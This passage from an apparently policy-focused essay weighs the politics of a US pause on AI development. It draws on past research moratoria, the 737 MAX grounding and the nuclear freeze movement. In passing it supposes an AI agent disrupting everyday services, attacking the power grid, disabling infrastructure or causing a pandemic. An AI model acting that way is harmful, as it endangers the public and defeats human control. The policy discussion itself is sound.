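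That pause lasted more than three years. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review to decide which of these experiments it would fund, although nobody had shown that the research was safe.

In both cases very few people had to stop, and they could keep their university jobs and work on something else. The experiments cost millions of dollars at most, and there was no product on sale. Genentech, the first big company based on the new DNA methods, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium ended. A funding agency could also stop most of the American work with a letter to its grantees, because it could withhold their grants. AI developers spend vastly more and raise the money themselves, so a government needs a law to stop them.

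The two cases also support setting an end date. In 1974 the scientists planned a meeting to decide what should follow, and the main moratorium lasted seven months. In 2014 the end of the pause depended on officials finishing a new policy. The Sanders–Casar pause has the same weakness, because its end also depends on officials writing rules.

### What could change the politics?

Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that only something at least as shocking would change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him. An AI agent might interrupt services people use every day or, at worst, disable critical infrastructure or cause a pandemic.

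Trump has halted a major American product before. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU followed, and Trump announced an American grounding three days after the crash. It lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion. He could act quickly because two similar crashes had made the danger hard to deny, other governments had already grounded the aircraft, and the aviation regulator had clear authority to do the same. No American agency has the same authority over AI training.

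The politics could also change without a disaster. An agreement with China would remove the argument that a pause would give China the lead, though it would take time to negotiate. A collapse in AI shares would weaken Trump's claim that the industry keeps the stock market rising, but it might also make him more anxious to help the industry. Rapid job losses would add support for a pause from voters who don't care about superintelligence. The 2028 election could give someone else the presidential veto.

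Public pressure alone may not be enough. Irreplaceable has modelled its campaign for a halt on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. About a million people marched in New York for a freeze in June 1982, and voters supported one in most of the states that held referendums that year. In May 1983 the House passed a non-binding resolution in favour, but President Reagan opposed it, and later that month the House voted to release money for a new nuclear missile. Historians still argue about how far the movement pushed Reagan towards the arms treaties he later signed.

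### Would a crisis bring a good pause?

A frightened Congress might pass a bad law. Wiblin expects that many legislators would know little about AI and would need a message simple enough to sell to the public, probably "ban superintelligence". He also expects people to be angry enough to want to hurt AI companies. Congress might then shut down popular products, which would be expensive, but leave alone the companies' internal research, where the danger may be greater. It might also forget to say what would end the pause. An unpopular and badly designed pause could collapse within weeks and make another harder to pass.

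There might equally be no pause. If an AI agent attacked the power grid, the Pentagon could argue that the country needed better AI to defend itself. If the agent came from China, calls to race would grow. Officials could also blame one developer and restrict only its models, much as they did with Anthropic in June. The summer's events support this view so far. Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill was still in committee in late November.

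Waiting for an accident is also a dangerous plan for people who want a pause, because the accident that persuades Congress might be irreversible. Like Whittlestone, Wiblin wants people to draft good legislation beforehand. The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress could move that fast partly because the Justice Department had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. After an AI disaster, legislators will probably also start from whatever text is ready, whether it comes from a safety group, an AI company or the Pentagon.
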